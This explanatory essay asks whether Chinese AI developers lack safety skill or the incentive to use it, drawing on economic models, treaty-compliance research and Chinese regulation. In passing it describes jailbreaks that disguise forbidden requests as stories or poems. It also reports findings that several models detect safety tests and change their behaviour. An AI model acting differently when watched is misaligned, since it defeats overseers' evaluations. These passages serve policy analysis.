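# How to tell whether Chinese AI developers lack safety know-how or the incentive to use it

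## The safety shortfall and the two explanations for it

Chinese companies build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world. Most of these are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out whole tasks as "agents". A model good enough to help a chemist or a programmer can also help a poisoner or a hacker, and many researchers worry that later systems could escape their operators' control. Leading Chinese developers publish fewer tests for these dangers than the most careful Western developers do, and outside testers often find their protections easier to get past. People who study the matter disagree about whether the companies don't know how to do better or know how but have little incentive to do it.

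### The developers and their open weights

Eight developers come up often. Four are large internet companies. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and Baidu, which runs a search engine, also train their own models. The other four are younger firms. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer. Moonshot makes Kimi, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) makes GLM, and MiniMax names its models after itself.

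Most of them release open weights. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own machines. At least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable models this way, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national-security risks of Chinese AI.

Chinese labs release open-weight models for several reasons. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many of them started from Llama, Meta's open-weight model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Openness then turned out to be good advertising. A Moonshot researcher told the China analyst Alex Colville that without it "no-one knows who we are" (*Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, Lingua Sinica). Even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has since published the weights of some of its flagships. *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes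 government support as a substantial cause, though not the only one, and says that some of the business plans built on free models may not last.

Open weights matter for safety because nobody can recall them once they are released. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted in its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are. But the companies that release these models usually also run them as online services, where they keep control. DeepSeek could quickly fix a weak safeguard on its own website, but not one in a copy that someone has already downloaded.

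### Safeguards, evaluations and two meanings of "safety"

A safeguard is anything that makes a model less likely to do harm. Developers can build safeguards into the model by training it on examples until it refuses, for instance, to explain how to make a nerve agent. They can also add a guard model, a second and usually smaller model that checks each request before the main model receives it, or each answer before the user does, and blocks the harmful ones. A company can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Some users try to "jailbreak" the model by wording a forbidden request so that the safeguards miss it, such as by presenting it as a bedtime story.

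A frontier-risk evaluation, by contrast, measures how dangerous the model is in the first place. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) compares such tests to drug trials and car crash tests. In one kind it describes, the wet-lab proxy study, people of varying expertise work in a secure laboratory on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The experimenters measure whether an AI model helps people work faster or more accurately than they could with published literature alone. Other evaluations check whether a model can break into computer systems or whether it deceives the people supervising it. A developer with decent safeguards but no such evaluations might block bomb recipes without knowing how much the model could help a skilled attacker. A developer can also have the evaluations but lack decent safeguards.

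For years, "AI safety" in China has meant content safety, which is control of whether a model says politically sensitive, obscene, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful things. To file a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator, a developer needs a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms across 31 categories of risk, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The model must also pass a very long list of test questions, refusing the ones it should without refusing ordinary ones. Some of this overlaps with frontier safety, since violence is among the categories, but most of it does not. A model could satisfy the regulator on every question about Tiananmen without anyone having checked what it knows about culturing pathogens.

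Chinese policy documents have begun to cover the second kind of danger. Knight and Singer point out that the government's AI safety framework of September 2025 discussed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves beyond human control. But the research firm SemiAnalysis reads the framework's latest version as still imposing no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

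The safety shortfall is the difference in safeguards and published risk testing between leading Chinese developers and the most careful Western ones. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, though it acknowledged that companies could have run such tests privately.

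The size of the shortfall depends on which American companies are used for comparison. Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, accepts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that Chinese safeguards are weaker than American ones on average, but he says much of the difference would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on their safety practices, put the American firms xAI and Meta in the same lower tier as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI hires from the same pool of engineers as the most careful laboratories, so a lack of know-how is a poor explanation for its low grade. This is a small piece of evidence that a company can fall short solely because it lacks the incentive to do better, but it does not show that the Chinese companies fell short for the same reason.

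### What the two explanations claim

Two landlords might leave their houses unsafe for different reasons. The first would gladly pay to make her old house safe, but she doesn't know that its wiring is a type that starts fires, and no electrician in town knows how to replace it. The second has smoke alarms and the tools to install them, but he leaves them in a cupboard because no inspector ever visits and his tenants pay the same rent either way.

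The know-how gap is the part of AI developers' safety shortfall that would close if they had the knowledge and practical skill, with their motives unchanged. The incentive gap is the part that would close if they gained more from safety or lost more without it, with their knowledge unchanged.

Know-how here includes practical skill as well as published knowledge. Anyone can download a paper on guard models, but it is harder to tune one so that it blocks a would-be poisoner's request and allows a chemistry student's. Much of that skill is tacit, and people learn it by doing the work on a live product with millions of users. A public method therefore does not by itself rule out a know-how gap.

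The two gaps need not add up to the whole shortfall. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 5 (in staff time, computing power and annoyed customers) and brings a benefit of 2 (in reputation and lower legal risk), so the developer leaves it out. Better know-how might cut the cost to 1, and the developer would then add the safeguard without caring any more about safety than before. A fine for leaving it out might instead raise the benefit to 6, and the developer would add it without having learned anything. Either remedy closes the whole shortfall in this case, so it makes no sense to ask which gap was the "real" cause. But if know-how cuts the cost only to 3 and the fine raises the benefit only to 4, the developer adds the safeguard only when both remedies are applied.

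The two explanations also become harder to separate over time, because a company under real pressure hires people and learns. An incentive that has no effect in the first month may produce the missing skill within a year or two.

### Why the answer matters

If Chinese developers lack knowledge, the easiest way for people abroad to help is to share it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that exchanging ways to test for dangerous capabilities could be among the most valuable results of talks between the two countries. He acknowledges that safety methods can also make models better at other things. His rule of thumb is that a country should probably want even an adversary to have a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

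Sharing safety know-how looks like a worse trade if Chinese developers lack the incentive to use it. They would still take the 2 percent gain in capability, because every developer wants capability, but the 25 percent gain in safety may go unused. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises a related worry, that better safety measures, or "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organisations develop AI faster. American policymakers had a similar concern about sharing with Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They hesitated because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it were more confident in its control over them.

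Where developers lack the incentive to use their safety know-how, regulators, customers and courts can provide it. A regulator can refuse to approve a service without biological-risk tests, a corporate customer can ask to see those tests, and a court can make the developer pay for harm. Most of this power is Chinese, but foreigners have some as buyers, since at least one person whom Colville's group met hoped that firms like Apple and Walmart would adopt Chinese models.

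Rules can also fail if the diagnosis is wrong. A developer that must run a test it does not understand will produce a document, and the official who receives it may be unable to tell a good test from a bad one. In both countries, the people with authority over AI lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models, while the people with that capacity often lack authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

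### Who leans which way

Knight and Singer come closest to stating the know-how view outright. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, they write that China "lacks the same technical infrastructure to measure and minimize catastrophic risks" as the United States, which has companies with large testing teams, independent evaluators, organisations that build filters for particular applications, and a government centre that draws on all of them. They think China must invest in technical capacity before cooperation is worth much. Sheehan adds that technical research on frontier safety has a longer history in America than in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and found that it represented the country abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

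This is decent evidence that China has fewer places where people learn to do safety work, but weaker evidence about why. Knight and Singer trace the missing infrastructure to Beijing's long preference for content control, so even their explanation involves motive. Chinese developers also seem to know where to find safety guidance. One who trains agents told Colville that their team had built its own safety framework and had drawn on METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models. Labenz heard of a large Chinese technology company with an agent that reads the American safety debate and reports on it every day.

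Colville leans toward the incentive explanation. In late 2025, when he was a researcher at the China Media Project, he asked in Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* why a country so fixated on regulating AI trails on something as basic as preventing jailbreaks. He had got DeepSeek and Qwen models to provide dangerous recipes with a trick that people were using on ChatGPT three years earlier. He attributes the gap to China's priorities, and the essay, as the China Media Project published it, tells readers to expect "China first, not safety first." Open-source AI has been a key state strategy since 2021, and a real fix would probably make the models less accessible, so he expects China to choose accessibility over the fix.

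His later visits to the labs produced similar evidence. He found companies under commercial pressure to ship agents quickly, and Moonshot technicians who called AI safety research "overrated" and thought their firm had too little computing power to need to worry about superintelligence. He warns that he spoke to only a few people at each company and that all of them were trying to make a good impression. But the technicians are unlikely to have called safety research "overrated" to impress a visitor who writes about safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after this year's big AI conference in Shanghai, similarly reports that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own.

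Another, simpler argument for the incentive view is that China could copy Western safety policies. Several Western developers have published frontier safety policies, which name the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. California, New York and the European Union have adopted versions of this idea in laws or official codes. Chinese regulators already impose content rules that are far more demanding, so they could plainly require such policies, and the companies could write them. This argument seems right about the documents but is less convincing about the tests, because a wet-lab study needs people who have run one before.

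Labenz offers a milder version of the incentive explanation. His best guess is that companies and officials in China both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping.

Some explanations are hard to classify as either a lack of know-how or a lack of incentive. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* identifies money as the main bottleneck. Chinese charity law and limits on foreign funding leave independent safety groups with almost no money, and a graduate who worries about AI risk is still expected to find a "real" job. Fewer careers in safety mean fewer skilled people, which contributes to a know-how gap, but Alibaba or Tencent could easily afford a testing team if they wanted one. Several people told the Asia Society that American limits on chip exports leave the labs with less computing power for testing. When chips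 are scarce, testing takes more away from other work, but the labs still decide how to use the chips they have. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was yet advanced enough to pose the risks that American firms talk about. If developers agree with him, they see little to gain from safeguards today, which is closer to a lack of incentive than a lack of know-how.

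Clement Neo's laboratory in Singapore tests Chinese models, and his team found that several of them notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo said that Western labs such as Anthropic had invested heavily in alignment research (work on making models do what their developers intend) aimed at this kind of risk, while Chinese labs had concentrated on capability benchmarks. He was comparing effort, not results, since an Anthropic model showed the behaviour more often than any other he tested. Both camps could quote his remark, because a lab that has spent years pursuing benchmark scores will be short of people who know how to do alignment research, but it also chose that priority.

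## Turning the two explanations into opposing predictions

### Why a low safety level proves nothing

A developer with weak safeguards might lack the skill to build better ones or a reason to use that skill, and its model looks the same from the outside either way. We can use a simple economic argument to explain why and to work out where to look instead.

Suppose a developer chooses a level of safeguards, s. Each unit of s brings it a benefit b, such as a better reputation, orders from cautious customers or less trouble with regulators. Safeguards also cost money, staff time and computing power, and each extra unit costs more than the last, because the easy measures come first. (Blocking a plain request for a bomb recipe is cheap, but catching one that someone has disguised as a bedtime story is not.) Let the total cost be k·s²/2, where k is large for a developer with little know-how and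 small for a skilled one. The developer then picks the s that makes

b·s − k·s²/2

as large as possible. A little more s adds b to the benefit and k·s to the cost, so the developer stops where those two are equal, at s = b/k.

Two invented companies, Able and Keen, both settle at s = 2, but for different reasons. Able has skilled engineers (k = 1) but gains little from safety (b = 2). Keen gains a lot from safety (b = 8), but its engineers are bad at it (k = 4). An outside tester who attacks their models will find the models equally weak, and repeating the same attacks, however many times, won't show which company lacks skill and which lacks incentive.

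They respond differently to changes. If someone publishes a free method that lowers k to 1 for anyone who uses it, Keen rises from 2 to 8, while Able stays at 2 because its k was already 1. If a regulator instead introduces a rule that raises b to 8, Able rises to 8 and Keen stays at 2, because Keen already gained that much from safety.

Able and Keen also spend different amounts on safeguards. At s = 2, Able spends 2 and Keen spends 8 for the same poor result. Safety budgets would be strong evidence if outsiders could see them.

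Most real companies are probably somewhere between these two. Midway, a third invented company, has b = 4 and k = 2, so it also settles at s = 2. The free method alone raises s to 4, the rule alone raises it to 4, and both together raise it to 8. Of the 6 units Midway gains with both, better know-how alone would add 2, better incentives alone would add 2, and the last 2 require both. An observer can still compare the two causes as ratios. Midway falls short of 8 by a factor of 4, and weak incentives and weak know-how each account for a factor of 2. A company with b = 6 and k = 3 would also settle at s = 2, but weak know-how would account for a factor of 3 and weak incentives for only 1.33.

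A very harsh rule can make even an unskilled company comply, so compliance alone doesn't demonstrate skill. If the rule raises b to 32, Keen reaches 8 despite its bad engineers, but it pays 128 for safeguards that would cost Able 32. An observer therefore also has to check how quickly, cheaply and well the company complied. Pressure also builds skill over time, so a company's behaviour in the first months after a change is better evidence than its behaviour three years later.

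### A similar dispute about treaties

In the 1990s, political scientists debated much the same question about why countries break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom do so on purpose, and that most breaches result from vague treaty language, limited capacity and the time that large social and economic changes take. One of their examples of limited capacity is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Four years after countries signed it, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-damaging chemicals. A group of experts found that the great majority of those that had not reported were developing countries, most of which couldn't do so without technical help.

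Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that countries may comply so often because they sign easy treaties. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She counts the wrong notes, finds no more than in a district that still rehearses, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, a treaty tests a country's willingness only if it demands something the country would not have done anyway. The paper cites research suggesting that even the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make.

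They also looked for cases where incapacity didn't explain noncompliance well. Countries often ignored the agreements of eleven international fisheries commissions. Monitoring catches is expensive, but the main offenders were often developed states that could have managed it if they had wanted to. Oil tankers are an even better case. Between 1954 and 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal amount. The next agreement required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water and allowed ports to detain ships that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Owners installed the tanks and compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

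The tanker owners look a lot like Able. Besides the change in the penalty, violations also became easier to catch, because an inspector can check a tank more easily than a discharge in the middle of the ocean. But a better chance of getting caught raises b just as a bigger penalty does, so both changes are changes in incentives.

Both sides of the dispute help in judging AI developers. Obeying a rule that asks for nothing new reveals little about how a developer would respond to a more demanding one. When a developer falls short, it also matters whether it was able to comply. Alibaba is much more like a rich fishing nation, which has the money to comply, than like a poor country struggling to count its chemicals. But experienced biological-risk testers take longer to acquire than patrol boats, even with enough money.

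### What each explanation predicts

Public evidence offers six places where the two explanations lead to different expectations.

| Test | If developers lack know-how | If developers lack incentive |
|---|---|---|
| A rule starts to bind | They comply late, partially or badly, and look for help | They comply quickly and competently once the penalty is real |
| Comparing harms and developers | Safeguards that need the same skill are weak everywhere, even where failure is costly | Safeguards are strong where regulators or customers punish failure and weak elsewhere |
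| Someone releases a safety method for free | They adopt it soon | They leave it unused, even if it is cheap or their own staff invented it |
| Outsiders publish criticism | They try to fix most faults, but the fixes are slow or fail | They quickly fix whatever embarrasses them and ignore the rest |
| Comparing domestic research with products | Chinese researchers publish little on the missing safeguards | Companies publish working safeguards that their own products lack |
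| Evaluations that nobody demanded | They attempt frontier-risk evaluations, but the attempts are crude | They run few or none until someone with power over them asks |

A new rule raises b and a free method lowers k, so they come closest to the two changes in the model. Comparing harms means looking at cases where k is similar but b differs a great deal. A company that can train a guard model to block political questions has much of the skill it needs to block questions about pathogens, though someone still has to know which of those questions are dangerous. Domestic research shows k fairly directly. Voluntary evaluations show how much a company values safety without outside pressure.

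Criticism is the hardest of the six to interpret. A public report of a jailbreak embarrasses the developer, which raises b, but it also describes the flaw, which lowers k. If the developer fixes the flaw the next day, either change could be the reason. The evidence is better when a critic told the developer privately first and the developer acted only after newspapers reported the flaw, because it already knew about the flaw before the publicity gave it a motive to act.

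Paperwork can make several of these tests unreliable. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The same paper cites a warning from Schuett, who studies how AI companies manage risk, that pausing development is so expensive that companies have strong reasons to comply only superficially. Writing a policy takes little technical skill and commits a company to little if nobody checks, so the number of policies is almost no evidence of whether companies lack know-how or incentive. A published safety test that includes its procedure and results is much stronger evidence.

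### How much a piece of evidence is worth

None of these tests will settle the matter alone, so an observer needs to combine their results. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of complying with a certain rule within a month if it lacks only incentive, and a 20 percent chance if it lacks know-how. Compliance within a month then has a ratio of 3 in favour of the incentive explanation. The safety shortfall itself has a ratio of about 1, because people proposed both explanations to account for it.

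Under Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains how to apply the rule to single cases in politics. Political scientists use "process tracing" to mean working out the cause of an event from detailed evidence about it.

Researchers who use process tracing often distinguish hoop tests, smoking guns and straws in the wind. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing adds little support. For example, the claim that a developer can't build a certain safeguard fails if the developer already runs the same safeguard in another product. A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation if found, but its absence barely weakens it. An example would be a leaked memo in which managers reject a working biological-risk filter because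 it might annoy customers. Suppose such a memo would surface 5 percent of the time if the incentive explanation were true and 0.1 percent of the time if the know-how explanation were. Finding it would multiply the odds in favor of the incentive explanation by 50, while not finding it would multiply them by about 0.95. Straws in the wind shift the odds only slightly either way. A small number of job adverts for safety researchers is one example, because a company that doesn't care about safety and a company that doesn't know whom to hire might both have few.

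Fairfield and Charman think these labels are unnecessary because evidence differs in degree, which the ratio already captures. They are right about the mathematics, but the labels help readers remember that a missing memo is not evidence of innocence.

Here is an invented case with four observations about one company. Each ratio is how many times more likely the observation is if the company lacks incentive than if it lacks know-how.

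| Observation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The company met a demanding new content rule within weeks | 3 |
| It blocks political requests far better than biological ones | 4 |
| It ran a biological-risk test that nobody had asked for, and made beginner's mistakes | 0.5 |
| It published a defence against jailbreaks that its own chatbot lacks | 2 |

An observer who starts with even odds multiplies 3 × 4 × 0.5 × 2 to get odds of 12 to 1 for the incentive explanation, a probability of about 92 percent.

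But the top two observations may have a single cause. Years of censorship rules have probably left this company with a large, experienced content department, and anyone who knows that it met the new content rule in weeks would already expect it to be good at blocking political requests. If only the larger of those two ratios counts, the odds are 4 × 0.5 × 2, or 4 to 1 for incentives, which is 80 percent. Someone who started out thinking the know-how explanation four times as likely would then end at even odds, instead of the 3 to 1 for incentives that they would get by counting both ratios.

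Counting only the larger ratio is a rough fix. The proper method, as Fairfield and Charman describe it, is to ask how likely each new observation is given the explanation *and* everything already counted. In one of their examples, a researcher hears a story in an interview and later finds the same story in an older newspaper article. The article adds less than it seems to, because the interviewee may have read it. Much of the public evidence about Chinese AI has this problem, since a single laboratory visit or test can appear in several articles.

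Fairfield and Charman also advise treating testimony as the evidence "this person told us X" and asking how likely the person was to say it under each explanation, whether or not X is true. If a company's spokesman says that it lacks the means to test for biological risks, he would probably say the same if the company had the means and didn't want to bother, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. Chayes and Chayes recognised a similar difficulty and called incapacity a "defence" that a country offers and that others may or may not accept.

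Fairfield and Charman suggest starting with equal odds or letting readers supply their own. Some general evidence favours the incentive explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. But this applies to AI developers everywhere. If incentives were equally weak in America and China, they couldn't explain why Chinese safeguards are weaker, so this evidence justifies only a small shift from even odds.

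All these numbers involve guesswork, and Fairfield and Charman admit that assigning them is partly arbitrary. They measure ratios in decibels and suggest that decisive evidence is around 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1. The invented company's 12 to 1 is only about 11 decibels. It would take five independent observations with a ratio of 4 each to get past 1,000, and independent observations are scarce. The case for writing the numbers down anyway is that people who weigh evidence already make these guesses. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, credits this point to his fellow political scientist Macartan Humphreys, who told him that stating the guesses explicitly makes them transparent and more reliable. Writing the ratios down also lets two people who disagree about Chinese developers find out which ratio they disagree about.

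Both gaps may be real. When two causes may both contribute, Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing a series of explanations that runs from mostly one cause, through an even mixture, to mostly the other. Able, Midway and Keen are a short series of this kind. It is much easier to rule out an extreme than to work out how much each cause contributes. Suppose that a company like Able would comply promptly with a new rule 60 percent of the time, one like Midway 50 percent and one like Keen 10 percent. Prompt compliance would then be strong evidence for Able over Keen, at 6 to 1, but would favour Able over Midway by only 1.2 to 1.

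### What blurs the line

Some developers may not believe their models are dangerous. In the model, b is the benefit the developer *expects*. Suppose each unit of safeguards would save it 200 if a disaster would otherwise happen. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent has b = 2, and one that puts it at 4 percent has b = 8. A convincing demonstration of the danger could therefore raise a developer's b from 2 to 8 without any new rule or skill. The engineers would be no better at building safeguards than before, though the change could look like a know-how gap closing because information caused it.

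Disbelief is also different from indifference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. A developer could be quite sure that its model will one day help a poisoner and still have a low b, because someone else will be harmed and the poisoning may never be traced back to the model. One way to tell the two apart is to show the developer a dangerous capability in its own model. A developer that had doubted the risk might then change its practices, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

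Tacit knowledge mainly complicates the test of free methods. A paper on a delicate training technique may lower Keen's k only from 4 to 3, because the rest of the skill comes with practice, so Keen's safeguards rise only from 2 to about 2.7. An outsider could easily miss the improvement and conclude that Keen doesn't care. So an unused method is good evidence of weak incentives only if the method is easy to use. A guard model that anyone can download and run in front of a chatbot is a fair test, much better than a forty-page paper of training advice. Failed attempts are also evidence that a company cares, since one that doesn't has little reason to try.

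Scarce computing power raises k even for a company whose engineers know exactly what to do. If Keen lacked chips rather than skill, it would gain little from a free method that saves no computing power, which would make it look as if it lacked incentive. It would also respond weakly to a moderate rule, as if it lacked know-how. Researchers can check for a chip shortage by looking at safeguards that need little computing power. A small guard model uses far less than the main model behind it, and publishing the results of a test the company has already run uses almost none. If these safeguards are missing along with the ones that need many chips, a chip shortage is unlikely to be the main reason.

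Secrecy is a worse problem because it hides the safety work itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, found a documented safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China. But it cautions that the Chinese companies may comply without documenting it publicly, and five is a small sample. Ten of the 30 agents had no documented framework, so the problem is not unique to Chinese companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that its authors know of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. The obstacles it lists for foreign auditors include legal barriers, differences of language and culture, and political reluctance to let them in.

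A company that runs no safety tests and one that runs them privately look identical to someone who reads only their publications. An American developer that must publish its safety framework under state law will also look more careful than a Chinese developer that does the same work and has no reason to publish it. But anyone can attack a released model and count how often it refuses, whatever its developer publishes, so these measurements deserve more weight than the absence of a published document.

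## Measuring how fast developers comply when a rule binds

A new rule is closer to an experiment than most public evidence about Chinese developers, because on a known date it changes their incentive to work on safety but not their engineers' skill. An observer can pick a rule with an effective date and a penalty, record how the products behaved beforehand, measure how long they take to change, and check whether the change is real or only on paper.

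### How to run the test

Testing has to start early, because nobody can test the old version of a chatbot once the company has updated it. An observer might send the same few hundred requests to each product every week from the day a draft rule appears. The observer could reasonably measure the response time from the release of the draft, the release of the final text or the date the rule takes effect, and the results can differ greatly. A company that changes its product a week before the deadline may have worked on the change since the draft appeared, or it may have ignored the rule until the last moment.

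The observer can also watch a product that the rule doesn't cover, such as the version of an app that the same company sells abroad. If the foreign version improves at the same time, the company may have planned the change anyway, or it may prefer to maintain one version. The observer should also reword the requests after the deadline. If a model declines the regulator's own test questions but answers them when they are rewritten as a poem, the developer has complied only formally.

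Fast compliance shows that a developer responds to incentives. It is evidence against a know-how gap only if the rule requires skills similar to those needed for frontier safety. If every Chinese company added warning labels to its chatbots overnight, that would not show that the companies could run a biological-risk test.

### Filing a chatbot with the regulator

Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. They released a number of major products after the rules took effect that August, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. So a binding rule can delay even a product that a company badly wants to launch. But outsiders had few public products to test beforehand, so they can't tell how much the companies improved them during the wait.

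The rules still require a filing for any public-facing service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Developers have made more than 6,000 filings, according to ChinaTalk, though the count appears to mix products with algorithms. Alibaba has 67 and DeepSeek has three. A developer must prepare the safety report and the list of blocked terms, and run 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. The review takes two to five months, and a failed application can delay the launch by up to a year.

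Those months are a poor measure of a developer's skill, because official review takes up most of them. Nick Corvino, who wrote the ChinaTalk article, contacted sellers of filing services on the shopping site Taobao while posing as a student start-up that had adapted a Qwen model. One seller promised to write the documents in 15 working days and expected the CAC to take about four months to review them. The CAC's public list doesn't help much either, since it shows who passed but not how many attempts they needed.

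The sellers quoted Corvino between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). One said that the agent writes the materials and the customer optimises the model. A well-written report is therefore weak evidence that the company behind it understands safety. Results on the test questions are harder to fake because the model itself has to answer them properly.

Many local governments give money or computing power only to companies that have filed, and some advertise millions of yuan. A developer that files promptly may want the subsidy as much as it wants to avoid a penalty, though either motive counts as an incentive.

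Companies that have passed through the same system still behave differently. When Colville tested Chinese models, those from Z.ai and Moonshot were more willing to discuss subjects such as China's human rights record than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. He also wrote in Lingua Sinica that DeepSeek's answers had become visibly more guarded after China's leaders endorsed the company and government services adopted its models. He offers this as a hypothesis that needs proper research, but it is what we would expect if DeepSeek already knew how to control its model's answers and tightened that control once it had more to lose.

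Much of this skill would help a company build a filter against biological misuse. But a biological-risk evaluation needs experts to design the tasks and judge the results, and compiling long lists of blocked terms doesn't prepare a company for that. So the filing record is fair evidence against a know-how gap in filters but almost no evidence against one in evaluations. As a guess, its likelihood ratio might be 2 in favour of the incentive explanation where the missing safeguard is a filter, and about 1 where it is an evaluation.

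The filing system has also created a market for expertise. RealAI, a Chinese company, sells adversarial testing, filtering, monitoring and help with the filing, and it publishes safety research. BotSmart tests models for "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to grade the answers. Baidu, ByteDance and the games company NetEase sell similar services, and Zhipu has said publicly that it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before release. Developers can therefore hire at least a few firms with safety expertise, though these sales don't show how good the firms are.

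BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028. It puts annual growth at 22.3 percent, but its market estimates imply about 28 percent, and Corvino considers those estimates inflated. He also doubts that demand for deeper safety work will grow while the CAC's rules and enforcement rarely stress weapons or misaligned models. Leading Chinese companies have done badly on tests of those risks, and regulators have done little in response.

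### The rules on human-like AI services

The rules on AI companions and other human-like services have a clearer timeline. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January, as Techdatorom (2025) reported. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Companies had 200 days to prepare from the draft and 96 from the final text.

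The rules require providers to detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and curb addictive use, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some of this is hard because a chatbot has to recognize danger from an ambiguous remark without treating every complaint about work as an emergency. That task resembles frontier safety a little more than blocking a list of terms does, because frontier safety also requires the model to judge what a person intends.

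The final text was easier on industry than the draft. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the draft covered services that imitate human personality or engage users emotionally. The final version covers only continuous emotional interaction and exempts tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft also required a "manual take-over" in dangerous situations, such as when a user talks of suicide. Providers now only have to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the research group Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes these changes. Concordia AI had expected regulators to drop the demands that industry would struggle to meet at scale. Doubao has about 345 million monthly users, so a manual take-over would have required many people on call.

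Regulators tightened protections for children at the same time. They banned virtual partners and family members for minors, required parental consent for users under 14, and replaced a single "minor mode" with several for different ages.

The softened rules are a weaker test because, as Downs and his colleagues argued about treaties, high compliance is less informative when a rule requires less. The manual take-over provision, which never took effect, was probably the one most likely to show which companies could handle a hard safety problem.

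Several big companies then withdrew the affected features. Tencent removed user-made companions from its Yuanbao app in June. Doubao told users on 3 July that its agent feature would go offline on the 15th. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Qwen announced the next day that it would disable human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by the 15th. *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, gives the opposite order, with Alibaba moving before ByteDance. Whichever moved first, these companies are rivals that watch each other closely, so three withdrawals in five or six weeks are weaker evidence than three independent observations would be.

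The fines are unlikely to have worried the companies much. They reach 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for a simple violation that a company refuses to correct and 200,000 yuan if people are harmed. But the fine alone understates the penalty, because the same regulator grants the permits that every Chinese chatbot needs, and a company that defies it over AI companions may have trouble getting its next model approved. The companies also complied despite protests from users who lost their chat histories.

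So a real penalty makes these companies act quickly. It is harder to tell whether they had the skill to comply, because withdrawing a feature doesn't require that skill. According to Trivium China, Alibaba took its agents offline until it could "figure out how to comply", which sounds as if it still lacked the know-how 96 days after the final text. But ByteDance told users it was adjusting its product. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), thought the companies might also want to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

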